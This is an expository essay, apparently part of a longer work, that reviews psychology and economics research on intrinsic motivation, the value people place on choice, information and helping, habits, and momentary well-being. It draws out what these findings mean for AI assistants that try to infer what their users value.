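Rewards affect how interesting people say a task is much less than how long they keep doing it. This difference was already present in the first experiment. Calder and Staw noticed that the Deci students' ratings of how much they enjoyed the puzzles did not differ between the groups or change between sessions.

Part of the explanation is that the two measures capture different things. A student can think a puzzle is good and still prefer to read *The New Yorker* for eight minutes. Her rating concerns the puzzle, while the time she spends on it depends on what else she could be doing, how many puzzles she has already done, and what she thinks is going on. Ryan and his colleagues admit that a break in the middle of an experiment is not ideal, because students may feel that they still have to perform. Students who have lost their pay might instead feel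 that they no longer owe the experimenter anything.

The ratings also have faults. A polite student will probably tell the experimenter that his puzzles were interesting, and she may not know whether she solved them for the money or for fun. Lepper and his colleagues thought that people infer their own motives partly from the circumstances, as an onlooker would, so a child who remembers drawing for a ribbon concludes that she can't have liked drawing much. Calder and Staw warned against treating such a conclusion as a loss of interest, since people can be wrong about why they did something.

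In Lehtivuori's analysis, people who were rewarded for doing a task well rated it as slightly more interesting but spent less of their free time on it. Perhaps they enjoyed succeeding, but the task had begun to feel like paid work. A researcher who used only one of these measures would conclude that the reward had increased or decreased intrinsic motivation, depending on whether they used the ratings or the free time.

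Brain imaging has not settled which to believe. *Beyond Reinforcement* describes a 2010 experiment by Kou Murayama and colleagues in which people played an enjoyable stopwatch game. Some expected money for good performance, while others received a similar amount as a surprise. Those who had expected money played less in their free time afterwards. In a second session without pay, their brain regions that respond to reward were also less active than the other group's, which makes it less likely that they had played less only in protest at losing their pay. However, Marsden, Ma and colleagues (2015) found that people who spent more free time on a task generally had weaker responses in some brain regions, so more activity does not always go with more interest.

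How long people choose to spend on a task in their free time is the closest of these measures to the counterfactual test, because the researcher has removed a consequence. If people continue after the payment ends, they were not doing the task only for the money. If they stop, the result is harder to interpret than in Alice's case, because they may never have liked the task, or the payment may have made them stop liking it.

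Even a perfect measure of intrinsic motivation would miss many ends, because people often pursue what they value most through activities they don't enjoy. Woolley et al. (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains*, found that people who were more intrinsically motivated kept to their resolutions better, and that increasing intrinsic motivation made US adults stick to their goals more. So a woman may give up the gym because it bores her, even though health matters to her as much as ever. How long she persists is better evidence of how she finds the gym than of what her ends are.

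The same caution applies to a 2013 study by Dominguez and colleagues, which found that children aged 4 to 6 ate more vegetables when they could choose which one to have, although they had rated the vegetables similarly beforehand. *Beyond Reinforcement* reports that the researchers thought choice had increased the children's intrinsic motivation to eat vegetables, but the children may simply have liked choosing. Economists have since used a cleaner method to test whether people value making their own decisions apart from what they get.

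### Life goals and well-being

Self-determination theory also divides life goals into intrinsic aspirations, such as close relationships, which are supposed to satisfy the three needs directly, and extrinsic ones, such as wealth, which depend on outside rewards or other people's approval. In the usual questionnaire, the Aspiration Index, people rate how important each goal is to them, how likely they are to achieve it and how far they already have.

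Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream*, combined 92 reports covering 70,110 people. Those who gave more importance to intrinsic aspirations had somewhat higher well-being (a correlation of 0.24) and slightly less ill-being, such as depression and anxiety (−0.11). For extrinsic aspirations, the correlation with well-being was only 0.02 across all scoring methods. But when the researchers looked at how far extrinsic aspirations dominated a person's goals, the correlations were −0.22 with well-being and 0.23 with ill-being.

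Much depends on how one measures dominance. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of someone who rates wealth 5, fame 6, image 7, growth 4, relationships 3, community 4 and health 3. Her ratings average 6 for the three extrinsic goals (wealth, fame and image), 3.5 for the four intrinsic ones and 4.57 for all seven. Her dominance score is her extrinsic average minus her overall average, or 1.43.

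Call the extrinsic average E and the intrinsic average I. The overall average is (3E + 4I)/7, so the score for dominance is

E − (3E + 4I)/7 = (4/7)(E − I).

In the example, this is 4/7 of 2.5, or 1.43. A person's score rises by the same amount whether she cares one point more about money, fame and looks or one point less about everything else. A woman who loses interest in her friends therefore scores as more "extrinsic" even if she cares no more about money, fame or looks than before.

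A negative correlation between dominance and well-being therefore doesn't show that wanting money or fame makes people unhappy. Suppose that extrinsic goals had no link with well-being at all, that intrinsic goals had a correlation of 0.24, and that people's averages for the two kinds of goal varied equally and had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Dominance would then have a correlation with well-being of

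(0 − 0.24) / √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = −0.24,

which is about what Bradshaw and colleagues found. (Some studies adjust for the overall average statistically instead of subtracting it, but this raises the same problem.) Their result for ill-being is harder to explain away. On the same assumptions, the weak link between intrinsic goals and ill-being would produce a correlation of only 0.11, about half of what they found. So a strong focus on wealth, fame and looks probably does have some connection of its own with distress.

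Another reason to treat the figures with care is that many of the studies counted satisfaction of the three needs as part of well-being. If a goal counts as intrinsic because pursuing it satisfies these needs, it is not very surprising that people who care about it report satisfied needs.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because people who already have good friends and enough money may find it easier to care about personal growth. A study by Christopher Niemiec and colleagues (2009), which Bradshaw and colleagues call perhaps the most decisive, helps address this because it followed college students over two years. Students with intrinsic and extrinsic goals were equally likely to achieve them, but well-being improved only among those who achieved intrinsic goals.

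### Good for someone, or wanted for its own sake

Even if the theory is right that people are better off when they pursue friendship than when they pursue fame, it doesn't follow that friendship is an end and fame only a means. Something can be good for a person without being one of her ends, as vegetables are for Alice if she eats them only for her health. A person can also have an end that cannot add to her well-being when it comes about, as a mother does if she wants her children to do well after her death.

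A defender of the theory could say that well-being is still a useful clue. If friendship makes people happier and wealth does not, perhaps they wanted friendship all along, and those who chase wealth have lost sight of it. This is plausible for people who say they want to be rich so that they can be happy, since Niemiec's result suggests that they are mistaken about what riches will do for them. But someone else may have wanted to be famous whether or not it made her happy, and she would have expected her well-being to be unchanged after two years.

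Self-determination theorists also reply that people take up extrinsic goals as substitutes for unmet needs. Bradshaw and colleagues describe how a languishing person might look for ways to be happy, see that the most popular people seem to be rich, famous and beautiful, and try to become like them. This doesn't work for long, because she gets used to what she has and starts comparing herself with people who have more, so she keeps raising her target. On this account, she wants money because she believes it will give her something else, so by definition she values it as a means.

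As evidence, Bradshaw and colleagues cite research by Tim Kasser and others in which the most materialistic adolescents were also the most disadvantaged. We would expect this if money stood in for unmet psychological needs, but also if people who are short of money simply want money.

A better test would meet the unmet need in another way and see whether the goal weakens. If a lonely man wants fame as a substitute for company, he should want it less once he has made close friends. If he wants it just as much, either it was never a substitute or it has since become an end in itself, as Allport thought means often do. Comparing average goals across people cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to follow the same people as their needs are met, and preferably vary how well those needs are met experimentally.

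The reply also creates a difficulty for the intrinsic aspirations. If extrinsic goals are means because people adopt them to satisfy needs, then close relationships could be means too, since the theory says they are good for us because they satisfy the need for relatedness. We can resolve this by distinguishing why humans come to want something from a particular person's reason for wanting it. A woman may love her sister because humans need closeness, but she doesn't visit her to satisfy that need. If she learned that a pill would satisfy it just as well, she would probably still want to visit.

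Physical health shows how little we can infer about an individual from the theory's classification of goals. The theory lists health as an intrinsic goal, but in some studies people's ratings of it correlate as strongly with their ratings of extrinsic goals as with their ratings of intrinsic ones. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that some people diet and exercise mainly to look thin. If such a person rated health "very important" on a questionnaire, an assistant that concluded she valued it as an end would give her the wrong kind of help.

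### Points, streaks and pay

Most of the behaviour that an AI system can learn from happens while some reward is on offer. A language-learning app, for example, might count consecutive days of practice, award points for finished lessons and send congratulations. If a woman uses the app to practise Spanish for half an hour a day, her log shows how much she practises with those rewards, but not how much she would practise without them, let alone whether she enjoys it.

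Removing the rewards would not give the right answer either. Deci's paid students spent more time on the puzzles while they were earning money, and less afterwards, than they had at first. An assistant that had seen only the paid second session would have overestimated their interest, and one that had seen only the unpaid third session would have underestimated it. The first session came closest to what they would have done if nobody had paid them, but no one could repeat it once the payments had ended.

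A developer who wants to know what people would do without an incentive should therefore measure their behavior before the incentive begins, or give the incentive to only a random subset of users. Comparing people who chose an app with streaks to people who chose one without does not show this, because those who like streaks will pick the app that has them, much as employees who like performance pay look for jobs that offer it.

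The laboratory figures may not apply to apps, but a streak resembles the rewards that reduced intrinsic motivation most in the experiments, since people know about it in advance and get it for turning up. The preschoolers' award was only a star and a ribbon, and it still had an effect, so a worthless badge could too.

An assistant may also reduce the interest it is trying to measure if its praise is controlling, such as telling its user she should keep going. In one experiment that Deci and his colleagues discuss, some participants received controlling praise ("Excellent, you should keep up the good work"), while others were told their scores and that they had done well above average. Those who received the controlling praise were less intrinsically motivated afterwards.

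Incentives may also create intrinsic motivation rather than weaken it. Someone who starts practising a language for the points may come to love it, just as Allport's student became absorbed in a subject he had taken because it was compulsory. In either case, a reward model trained on last year's logs would reflect motives she no longer has.

If she stops practising when the streak disappears, the assistant still should not conclude that she doesn't care about Spanish. She may want to talk to her husband's parents, who speak only Spanish, and may never have enjoyed the exercises. In that case, the streak helped her do something dull that served something she values, and the assistant would do better to suggest a weekly call with her in-laws than to stop mentioning Spanish.

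## Experiments that separate an act from its consequences

The pay may already have changed how much Deci's students liked the puzzles by the time he stopped paying them. Other experimenters have designed experiments in which the usual consequence of an act is missing, worthless or the same whatever the subject does. They have used these to test whether people intrinsically value making decisions, learning things and helping others, and to find out why a rat presses a lever.

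### What deciding is worth

Deciding for yourself is usually useful because you know what you want better than a stranger does. A manager who won't delegate may enjoy being in charge, or may just expect her staff to do the job badly. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value being in charge, apart from the results, in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

Their experiment has two roles, a principal and an agent. Whoever is in charge picks one of two risky projects and how much effort to put into it. Effort equals the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and it costs points, which participants later exchange for money. The principal starts out in charge. Before she learns the agent's plan, she names the lowest effort at which she would let him take over. If he has chosen at least that much effort, he takes over. It is in her interest to name her true limit,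 because a higher one could prevent a handover she wanted and a lower one could force a handover she didn't want.

The experimenters then turn her choices into two lotteries, without telling her where the lotteries come from. The control lottery has the odds and payoffs she would have faced by staying in charge. The delegation lottery has those she would have faced by delegating to an agent who only just met her limit. She has nothing to decide within either lottery. For each one, she names the smallest guaranteed payment she would accept instead.

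At her limit she was indifferent between keeping control and delegating, so if she cared only about payoffs, she would price the two lotteries equally. If she prices the delegation lottery higher, the difference is how much extra she required to give up the decision.

The choices in this example are invented, but the payoffs come from one of the actual games. The principal's preferred project pays her 220 points if it succeeds, and the agent's preferred project pays her 190. Either project pays her 100 if it fails. An effort of E costs whoever is in charge 0.01E² points. The principal chooses an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points, and says she would hand over the decision only to an agent who puts in at least 70.

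| Lottery | Chance of success | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60% | 220 − 36 = 184 | 100 − 36 = 64 | 136 |
| Delegation | 70% | 190 | 100 | 163 |

If the principal prices each lottery at its average, deciding is worth 27 points to her. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would have let an agent who put in an effort of just 40 decide, because a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100 also average 136. People rarely price lotteries at their averages, since most dislike risk, so the experimenters ask for the prices. The lotteries also pay another participant what the agent would have earned, so that generosity affects both stages alike.

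Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) report in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* that the average premium in the original Swiss experiment was also 27 points. They repeated the experiment with students in France and Japan and found average premiums of 19 to 42 points, or 13 to 25% of the lotteries' value. At the French exchange rate, that is between about 50 cents and one euro. On average, 89% of participants priced their delegation lotteries higher.

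Ferreira and colleagues also tested what people were paying for. In one version, they replaced the agent with a computer program that chose its effort at random, so that nobody else was involved. In another, the program's decisions also affected a human bystander. The premium should have been smaller without the bystander if people wanted power over others, and smaller with a program than with a person if they wanted independence from others. With only the program, the premium was 37 points in France and 41 in Japan, and involving other people did not raise it significantly. The researchers conclude that people mainly want to carry out their own decisions, but note that Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017), using a different design, found that people did pay for independence from others.

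If people simply set their limits too high, the premium would also stay the same whoever took over. Ferreira and colleagues checked several other explanations and their result held up, but they admit that the task is abstract and demanding.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), use a much simpler test. Each participant makes ten choices between two lotteries while the researchers adjust one of the prizes to find a pair she likes equally. She can then pay to choose between them herself, or let a stranger choose for her. Because she likes both equally, choosing can't get her a lottery she prefers.

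Among 1,422 people online, the average participant would pay 5% of a lottery's expected value to choose between the two lotteries themselves. But 27% would pay to have the stranger choose, and 19% would not pay either way. The method depends on people being indifferent between the lotteries, and they seem to have been, since those who kept the choice split 49% to 51%.

When participants could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person, the premium halved. Among those whose earlier choices had been most consistent, the premium was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that people were paying partly to stop another person deciding for them, a motive that Ferreira and colleagues failed to find. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which result to trust.

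It is easier to believe that the preference exists at all. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* found it in large samples from nine countries, though its strength varied a lot. What people would pay in the online experiment was unrelated to their scores on standard questionnaires about autonomy and control, including one from self-determination theory. Freundt and colleagues point out that these questionnaires mostly measure how much control people think they have, while the experiment measures how much they want.

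These designs equalize monetary payoffs but don't control for feelings. A participant may pay to choose a lottery herself because she expects to regret letting a stranger pick the losing one, in which case choosing is a means of avoiding regret. The offer itself may also matter, since someone who would pay to keep a choice might have been happier if she had never been offered it. This is the non-comparability problem that Bernheim and colleagues described.

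### Paying for news that is no use

People normally want information as a means to something else. For example, they check a weather forecast to decide what to wear. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested whether people also want it for its own sake by selling them information they could not use (*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*).

Forty staff and students at the University of Melbourne repeatedly played a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal odds. During the 18-second wait for each result, they watched five cards turn over, one at a time, from whichever of two sets they had chosen. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The players knew that their choice of set could not change the result. The informative set cost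 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which they paid only if they won.

Players picked the informative set 44% of the time overall and gave up about 3% of their available winnings for it. They picked it far more often than not when it was free and less often at each higher price, but some still bought it at 5 cents, a quarter of the prize. Bennett and colleagues stress that purchases at every price were significantly above zero, but a few accidental choices would be enough to produce that result. It is more telling that players bought the information about as often in the last round as in the first, so they were not just learning how the cards worked.

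Other researchers have found much the same. In *Costly curiosity*, people chose to learn the result of a gamble early about 80% of the time when it was free, and the size of the prize made little difference. According to *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, people have also exerted physical effort and endured pain for such information.

None of this shows that people value information as an end. They may be curious and want to know for the sake of knowing, or they may find uncertainty unpleasant and buy information to relieve it. Bennett and colleagues' model, which penalizes each moment of uncertainty, predicted the choices of 37 of the 40 players better than a model in which only money mattered. But they acknowledge that a bonus for information would predict exactly the same choices. As with the trips to the gym, observing more of the same choices would not settle which explanation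 is right.

People may also want good news early so that they can savour it. This should make them keener to hear about likely wins than likely losses, whereas someone who hates uncertainty should want to know either way. Embrey, Liew and colleagues, in *Do you want to know a secret?* (2020), point out that savouring and dislike of uncertainty lead to similar predictions when the wait is short, as it was in Melbourne. *To know or not to know?*, a review of research on animals, adds that mammals and birds also prefer to get news even when they can't use it. It suggests as one possible explanation that mechanisms that evolved for finding food, where information is usually useful, also operate when it isn't.

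Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, develop Pierson and Goodman's more awkward idea that the news is useful after all because it tells people whether to start planning. They asked 227 people to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, after which they might win or lose $1,000, and asked whether they would pay to learn the outcome at the start.

In Bari and Gershman's model, planning has a cost and pays off only if the event happens. In their sample calculation, planning costs 0.8 and brings 1.5 if the event happens, the news costs 0.1, and forgetting about the whole thing is worth 0.25. If the chance of the event is 70%, buying the news and then planning only if necessary is worth

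0.7 × (1.5 − 0.8) − 0.1 = 0.39.

Planning without the news is worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.25, no better than forgetting about it, so the news adds 0.14. If the event is certain, getting the news loses 0.1. People wanted the news more when the event was more likely, which roughly fits the calculation, although their choices were hypothetical.

If this account is right, people wanted the news as a means, and the experimenters had removed only its most obvious use. The account is plausible when $1,000 is at stake and people have an hour to think. But no one can plan much in 18 seconds with 20 cents, so the Melbourne players probably wanted either the knowledge or the relief.

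### Helping when it is easy to leave

People who help someone in distress may want that person to be better off, or may want to stop feeling bad themselves. The psychologist Daniel Batson proposed that feeling empathy for someone produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person, not oneself (Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*).

Batson and colleagues (1981), in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?*, tested this by giving people another way to feel better. Female students watched a young woman, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her remaining shocks. Elaine was an actress, and nobody was actually shocked. The experimenters told some students that they could leave soon if they did not help, and others that they would have to keep watching. They raised or lowered empathy by describing Elaine's values and interests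 as similar to or different from the student's own.

A student who wants only to end her own distress should leave if she can, because leaving is less unpleasant for her than taking the shocks. Someone who wants Elaine to stop suffering gains nothing by leaving. The table shows what each motive predicts and what the 44 students did, with 11 in each condition.

| Empathy | Escape | If helping is a means to one's own relief | If empathy makes Elaine's welfare an end | Students who helped |
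|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Few help | Few help | 2 of 11 |
| Low | Hard | Many help | Many help | 7 of 11 |
| High | Easy | Few help | Many help | 10 of 11 |
| High | Hard | Many help | Many help | 9 of 11 |

The predictions differ only for students with high empathy and an easy escape, and nearly all of them helped. (Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies*, a teaching site, reports 62% for low empathy and hard escape, but 7 out of 11 is 64%.) The groups were tiny, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 10 helpers and 2.

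A student who leaves the room no longer sees Elaine but still remembers her. Other researchers later varied whether people expected to keep thinking about the victim, and found that those with high empathy helped more even when they expected to forget. Guilt is harder to remove. In-Mind's *Altruism* observes that people may help to avoid feeling ashamed of their callousness or to feel pleased with their kindness, and that even a soldier who dives on a grenade may be avoiding the guilt of letting others die.

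The psychologist Robert Cialdini and others argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. When Cialdini's group gave people a pill that supposedly froze their mood for a while, those with high empathy helped less. Batson's group reported in 1989 that people with high empathy helped just as much when they expected something else to cheer them up soon.

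Another proposal was that empathic people help in order to share the victim's joy when things improve. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three tests of this idea. In one, some participants expected to hear how the person they helped was doing, while others did not. In the other two, people were told that the chance of good news about someone in need was 20%, 50% or 80%, then chose whether to receive an update. People seeking shared joy should have wanted the update more when good news was more likely. None of the three experiments matched the joy explanation's predictions.

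In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection. They asked people how much they would help a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and found that empathy no longer predicted helping once they took account of "oneness", the feeling that the other person is partly oneself. The situations were imagined and the argument relies on statistical adjustment, so the evidence is weaker than a good experiment would provide. It is also unclear that oneness would make helping selfish, since a woman who thinks of her sister as part of herself might still want her sister to be well for no further reason.

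Batson's experiments are evidence against the simplest selfish explanation of why people who feel empathy help others, which is that they want to escape an unpleasant sight. The experiments can't rule out every private reward a person might get from helping, but they count against assuming, as Bernheim and colleagues' method does, that people ultimately care only about their own feelings. An assistant built on that assumption might respond to a user's worry about her sick father by suggesting ways to worry less.

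### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists can't ask a rat why it presses a lever, so they make the food it earns unappealing. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused to eat that kind. They then returned the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered food.

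Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they earned by pressing a lever pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike the pellets they got for free. Since no pellets arrived during the test, the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to food they disliked. They must have remembered which food the lever produced and known that they no longer wanted it. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, gives good evidence that pressing was a means of getting the food.

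In 1982 Adams reported that the result depends on practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after he devalued the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. If applied mechanically, the counterfactual test would class lever-pressing as an end for the second group. The usual explanation is that these rats had formed a habit, so the sight of the lever triggered pressing regardless of what it led to.

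Changing the situation helps to tell a habit from an end. Suppose Alice learns that the vegetables she buys every Thursday do nothing for her health, but she keeps buying them. If this is only a habit, it should weaken when the shop rearranges its shelves or she starts ordering online. If she likes vegetables, she will look for them in the new place and complain when they run out.

Training people and then devaluing the reward, as Adams did, would be a convenient way to measure how much of their behaviour is habit, and in 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have made it work. Their participants practised pressing buttons for chocolates and corn chips, then ate one of the two until they had had enough. After one day of practice, people pressed less for the snack they were full of, but after three days they kept pressing for it.

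*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (Sanne de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training. The experiments used several published tasks, in which people worked for rewards or to avoid something unpleasant, and included two attempts to repeat the snack experiment. Longer practice did not make people more likely to carry on once the outcome had lost its value in any of the five.

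Everyday habits can take years to form, so the failures do not show that people lack them. But they are a reason to be careful about calling a behavior a habit just because a person persists with it in a laboratory. The person may still want another chocolate, may not have noticed the change, or may be pressing because they think the experimenter wants them to.

### Looking for the missing consequence

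Each of these experiments deals with one consequence, so the designs work best when people have only one likely motive apart from the act itself. With five plausible consequences, testing every combination of present and absent takes 32 conditions.

Small stakes help because they have few further effects. A lottery ticket worth a couple of pounds is unlikely to affect anyone's career or marriage, so researchers can make two tickets equally attractive, which they couldn't do with two jobs. But people may indulge a whim when it costs them pennies. Freundt and colleagues found a similar premium in a laboratory with higher stakes, but it was still only about 0.22 Swiss francs. Such small sums are weak evidence that people would take a 5% pay cut to be their own boss.

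An AI assistant is well placed to copy these designs because it sees many small decisions and can often wait for a consequence to disappear by itself. Suppose a woman checks flight prices every morning and then books her flight. If she stops checking, she wanted the prices only as a means to a cheap ticket, and the assistant should stop sending them. If she keeps checking for weeks, she may enjoy following them, be hoping for a refund, or be in the habit of opening the app with her coffee. The assistant could ask her which it is, or leave the prices out of her morning summary and see whether she looks for them.

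Sometimes the assistant can easily separate the act of choosing from its consequences. If its user likes two restaurants equally, it can offer to pick one. If she would rather pick for herself, she probably values choosing itself, at least for dinner, and the assistant should bring her options in future instead of making bookings. If she is relieved not to have to decide, she may be like the 27% who would pay a stranger to choose. The assistant could not have learned which was true just by watching her choose restaurants, even for years.

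## Recording how people feel from moment to moment

While Alice is eating her vegetables, her assistant could ask her how she feels. If she likes vegetables, she should be enjoying them more than she would ice cream, and if she eats them only for her health, she should be enjoying them less. Her health won't have changed by the end of the meal, so her answer may show how she finds vegetables apart from their effects, which her choice of dinner could not show.

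Psychologists have used experience sampling, a method associated with Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, for decades. People carry a device that prompts them at many moments in daily life. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2007) describes the usual questions: where people are, what they were doing just before the prompt, who they were with, and how strongly they feel happy, angry, tired or impatient. People answer at once, so they have little to remember. In 2007 this was too expensive to do with large, representative samples, but smartphones have made it easier. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used more than a million such reports.

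Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and others proposed a cheaper substitute, the day reconstruction method, in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). They asked 909 employed women in Texas to divide the previous day into episodes. For each episode, the women wrote down when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with. They also rated 12 feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). In 2006 the same team tried a shorter telephone version on 3,982 Americans, who rated six feelings during three randomly chosen 15-minute periods.

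The diaries seem to capture real memories. Tiredness is lowest around noon in both the Texas diaries and experience sampling, although most people would guess that they get steadily more tired through the day.

### Scores for ordinary activities

Krueger and colleagues report these average ratings of happiness, on the scale from 0 to 6:

| Activity | Diaries, women in Texas | Telephone survey, men and women |
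|---|---|---|
| Working | 3.74 | 3.82 |
| Commuting | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Childcare | 4.06 | 4.59 |
| Socializing | 4.48 | 4.74 |
| Exercising | 4.77 | 5.09 |

In the telephone survey, stress, sadness or pain outweighed happiness during 27% of working time, but only about 12% of time with friends.

How much people say they enjoy childcare depends on how they are asked. When the researchers asked 252 similar women how much they liked 13 activities in general, childcare came second. In the diaries, it came ninth for enjoyment, while socializing after work rose from seventh to first. A woman answering the general question may work out how much she ought to enjoy her children, or worry about sounding like a bad mother. The telephone ratings for childcare are half a point higher than those in the diaries, perhaps because respondents also thought about it in general, or because the survey included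 men.

Similarly, when asked how they generally felt while driving, drivers of luxury cars reported feeling much better than drivers of cheap cars did. When they reported on particular trips, the two groups differed only when driving for fun, which was 2% of the time. A person choosing a car probably predicts how she will feel in it much as she would answer the general question. People's choices can therefore reflect mistaken beliefs about their feelings.

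Activities explained only 6% of the variation in happiness between episodes, so the averages reveal little about how any one person felt at a particular time. Small differences also need careful interpretation because the order of the questions affected the ratings. People who rated happiness before the other feelings gave it 4.35 on average, while those who rated it last gave it 3.99. That gap is more than a third of the gap between commuting and socializing, although the researchers randomized the order so that it would not bias their comparisons.

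### Feelings as a measure of reward

The economist Thomas Juster and his colleagues used the term "process benefit" for what a person gets from the time she spends on an activity, apart from what the activity produces. They imagined Robinson Crusoe dividing his day between working, cooking and eating. In an earlier theory by Gary Becker, cooking mattered to him only because of the meal. Juster's group allowed him to like or dislike the cooking too, and counted the meal when he ate it. Krueger and colleagues follow them and write a person's well-being as

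U = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + …,

where t₁ is the length of the first episode and v₁ is how good it feels on average.

Reinforcement learning makes the same distinction. The feeling in each episode corresponds to reward, and the total from now on corresponds to value. Suppose Crusoe cooks for an hour at a score of 2 and then eats for half an hour at 6, for a total of 5. An hour and a half on the beach at a score of 3 would have given him 4.5. The scores show that he likes cooking less than the beach and does it for the meal, whereas someone who saw only his choice might conclude that he prefers cooking.

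The sum doesn't depend on Crusoe choosing well, either. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is a problem for observers who must infer both a person's wants and her mistakes from her behaviour. Anyone who can measure her feelings directly avoids that problem, as long as feelings are what she wants.

### Feelings that look ahead

The comparison with reward fails because people's feelings also depend on what they expect to happen. People who exercised on the day of the telephone survey grew happier as the exercise approached and less happy after it ended, although Krueger and colleagues could fit only straight lines to their data. Crusoe may likewise enjoy chopping vegetables because he is looking forward to dinner. Worry about the future can also make people feel worse, and some of the stress they report at work is surely about what will happen if they miss a deadline.

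In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) tested more directly what momentary happiness depends on. They had 75 people choose repeatedly between two racing cars. The players could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, but had to learn from earlier races how likely it was to win. They considered both the points and the chance of winning when choosing. Every three or four races, they reported how happy they were.

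Their happiness depended on their chances and on surprise, and the size of the prize added little. In the model that fitted best, each race contributes

a·p + b·(w − p)

to happiness, and older races count for less. Here p is the player's estimate of her car's chance of winning, and w is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. A win at 80% odds brings a surprise of 0.2, and a win at 20% odds brings 0.8. Both weights were positive, and b was larger than a.

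The size of the prize may have made little difference because the players cared about winning and not about points, but that would not explain why an unexpected win felt better. Prizes do matter in some games. According to *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, Rutledge and others had earlier found that happiness in an economic game depended on earnings, expected earnings and the difference between them. *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, a review, argues that mood reflects the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes.

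Surprise distorts a record of people's ends. Take the woman who goes to the gym only for her health, which is worth 10 to her, and suppose that she feels nothing except surprise. Reinforcement learning has a standard formula for it:

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward she gets, plus the discounted value of where she has arrived, minus the value of where she was. If she was certain at the gym that she would become healthy, being there was already worth 10, so becoming healthy brings 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If she thought her chance was only 50%, it brings 10 − 5 = 5. Her one end would score 0 or 5 depending on what she had expected.

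This is the shaping formula again, with her expectations as the potentials. It wouldn't harm an assistant's planning if her expectations in each situation stayed the same, but people's expectations change as they learn.

Momentary feelings can still reveal that people care about things they aren't paid for. Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, had 33 people pick between two boxes, one of which usually paid more, and then steer a cursor past four barriers. Hitting a barrier cost them nothing, and all 33 said afterwards that they had believed this. Yet their average happiness was 63.5 after a clean run and 60.0 after a collision. Picking the better box made a similar difference, 63.8 against 59.5. The players may have valued steering well for its own sake, or they may just have been annoyed at having to get around a barrier.

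### Pleasant, rewarding and satisfying

People care a great deal about some activities that are not much fun at the time. White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, adapted the day reconstruction method to ask what people thought about each activity as well as how it felt. Work and time with children were relatively low in pleasure, but people considered them rewarding. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that work scored highest for reward, with time with children not far behind. Commuting scored low on both pleasure and reward.

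People may call an activity "rewarding", in the everyday rather than the machine learning sense, because they value it for its own sake or because of what it leads to. A father who finds bath time tedious but rewarding may value looking after his daughter for its own sake, or he may be thinking of the adult she will become. A nurse may find her shift rewarding because her patients recover. Asking people for their thoughts as well as their feelings picks up ends that feelings miss, but it also lets consequences affect the answers again.

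Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. In the Texas study, the answers had a correlation of 0.44 with people's feelings over the day, or about 0.70 after Krueger and colleagues allowed for noise in both measures. The two can point in opposite directions. Among about 800 women in Columbus, Ohio, and as many in Rennes, France, 26% of the Americans and 13% of the French were very satisfied with their lives. But the Americans spent 18.8% of their waking time in a mainly unpleasant state and the French only 16%. Krueger and colleagues suspect that Americans are readier to give extreme answers. (Their measure of unpleasant time avoids this problem, because it only asks whether a negative feeling was stronger than the positive ones.)

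Life satisfaction is closer to value than to reward. A woman asked how satisfied she is with her life can count her savings, her prospects and her children's progress, even if they don't affect how she feels on Tuesday morning. Including them makes her answer more complete, but it also mixes her ends with her means.

### The dispute over income

The difference matters when asking whether money makes people happy. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a telephone poll. According to *The Money Buffer Effect in China*, they found that people with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, but that day-to-day feelings were no better above about $75,000 a year. In Killingsworth's experience sampling, however, average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond that level.

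The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness levels off with higher income only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. For someone at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope above $100,000 was less than a fifth of the slope below it. In the middle of the range, happiness rose steadily with income, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

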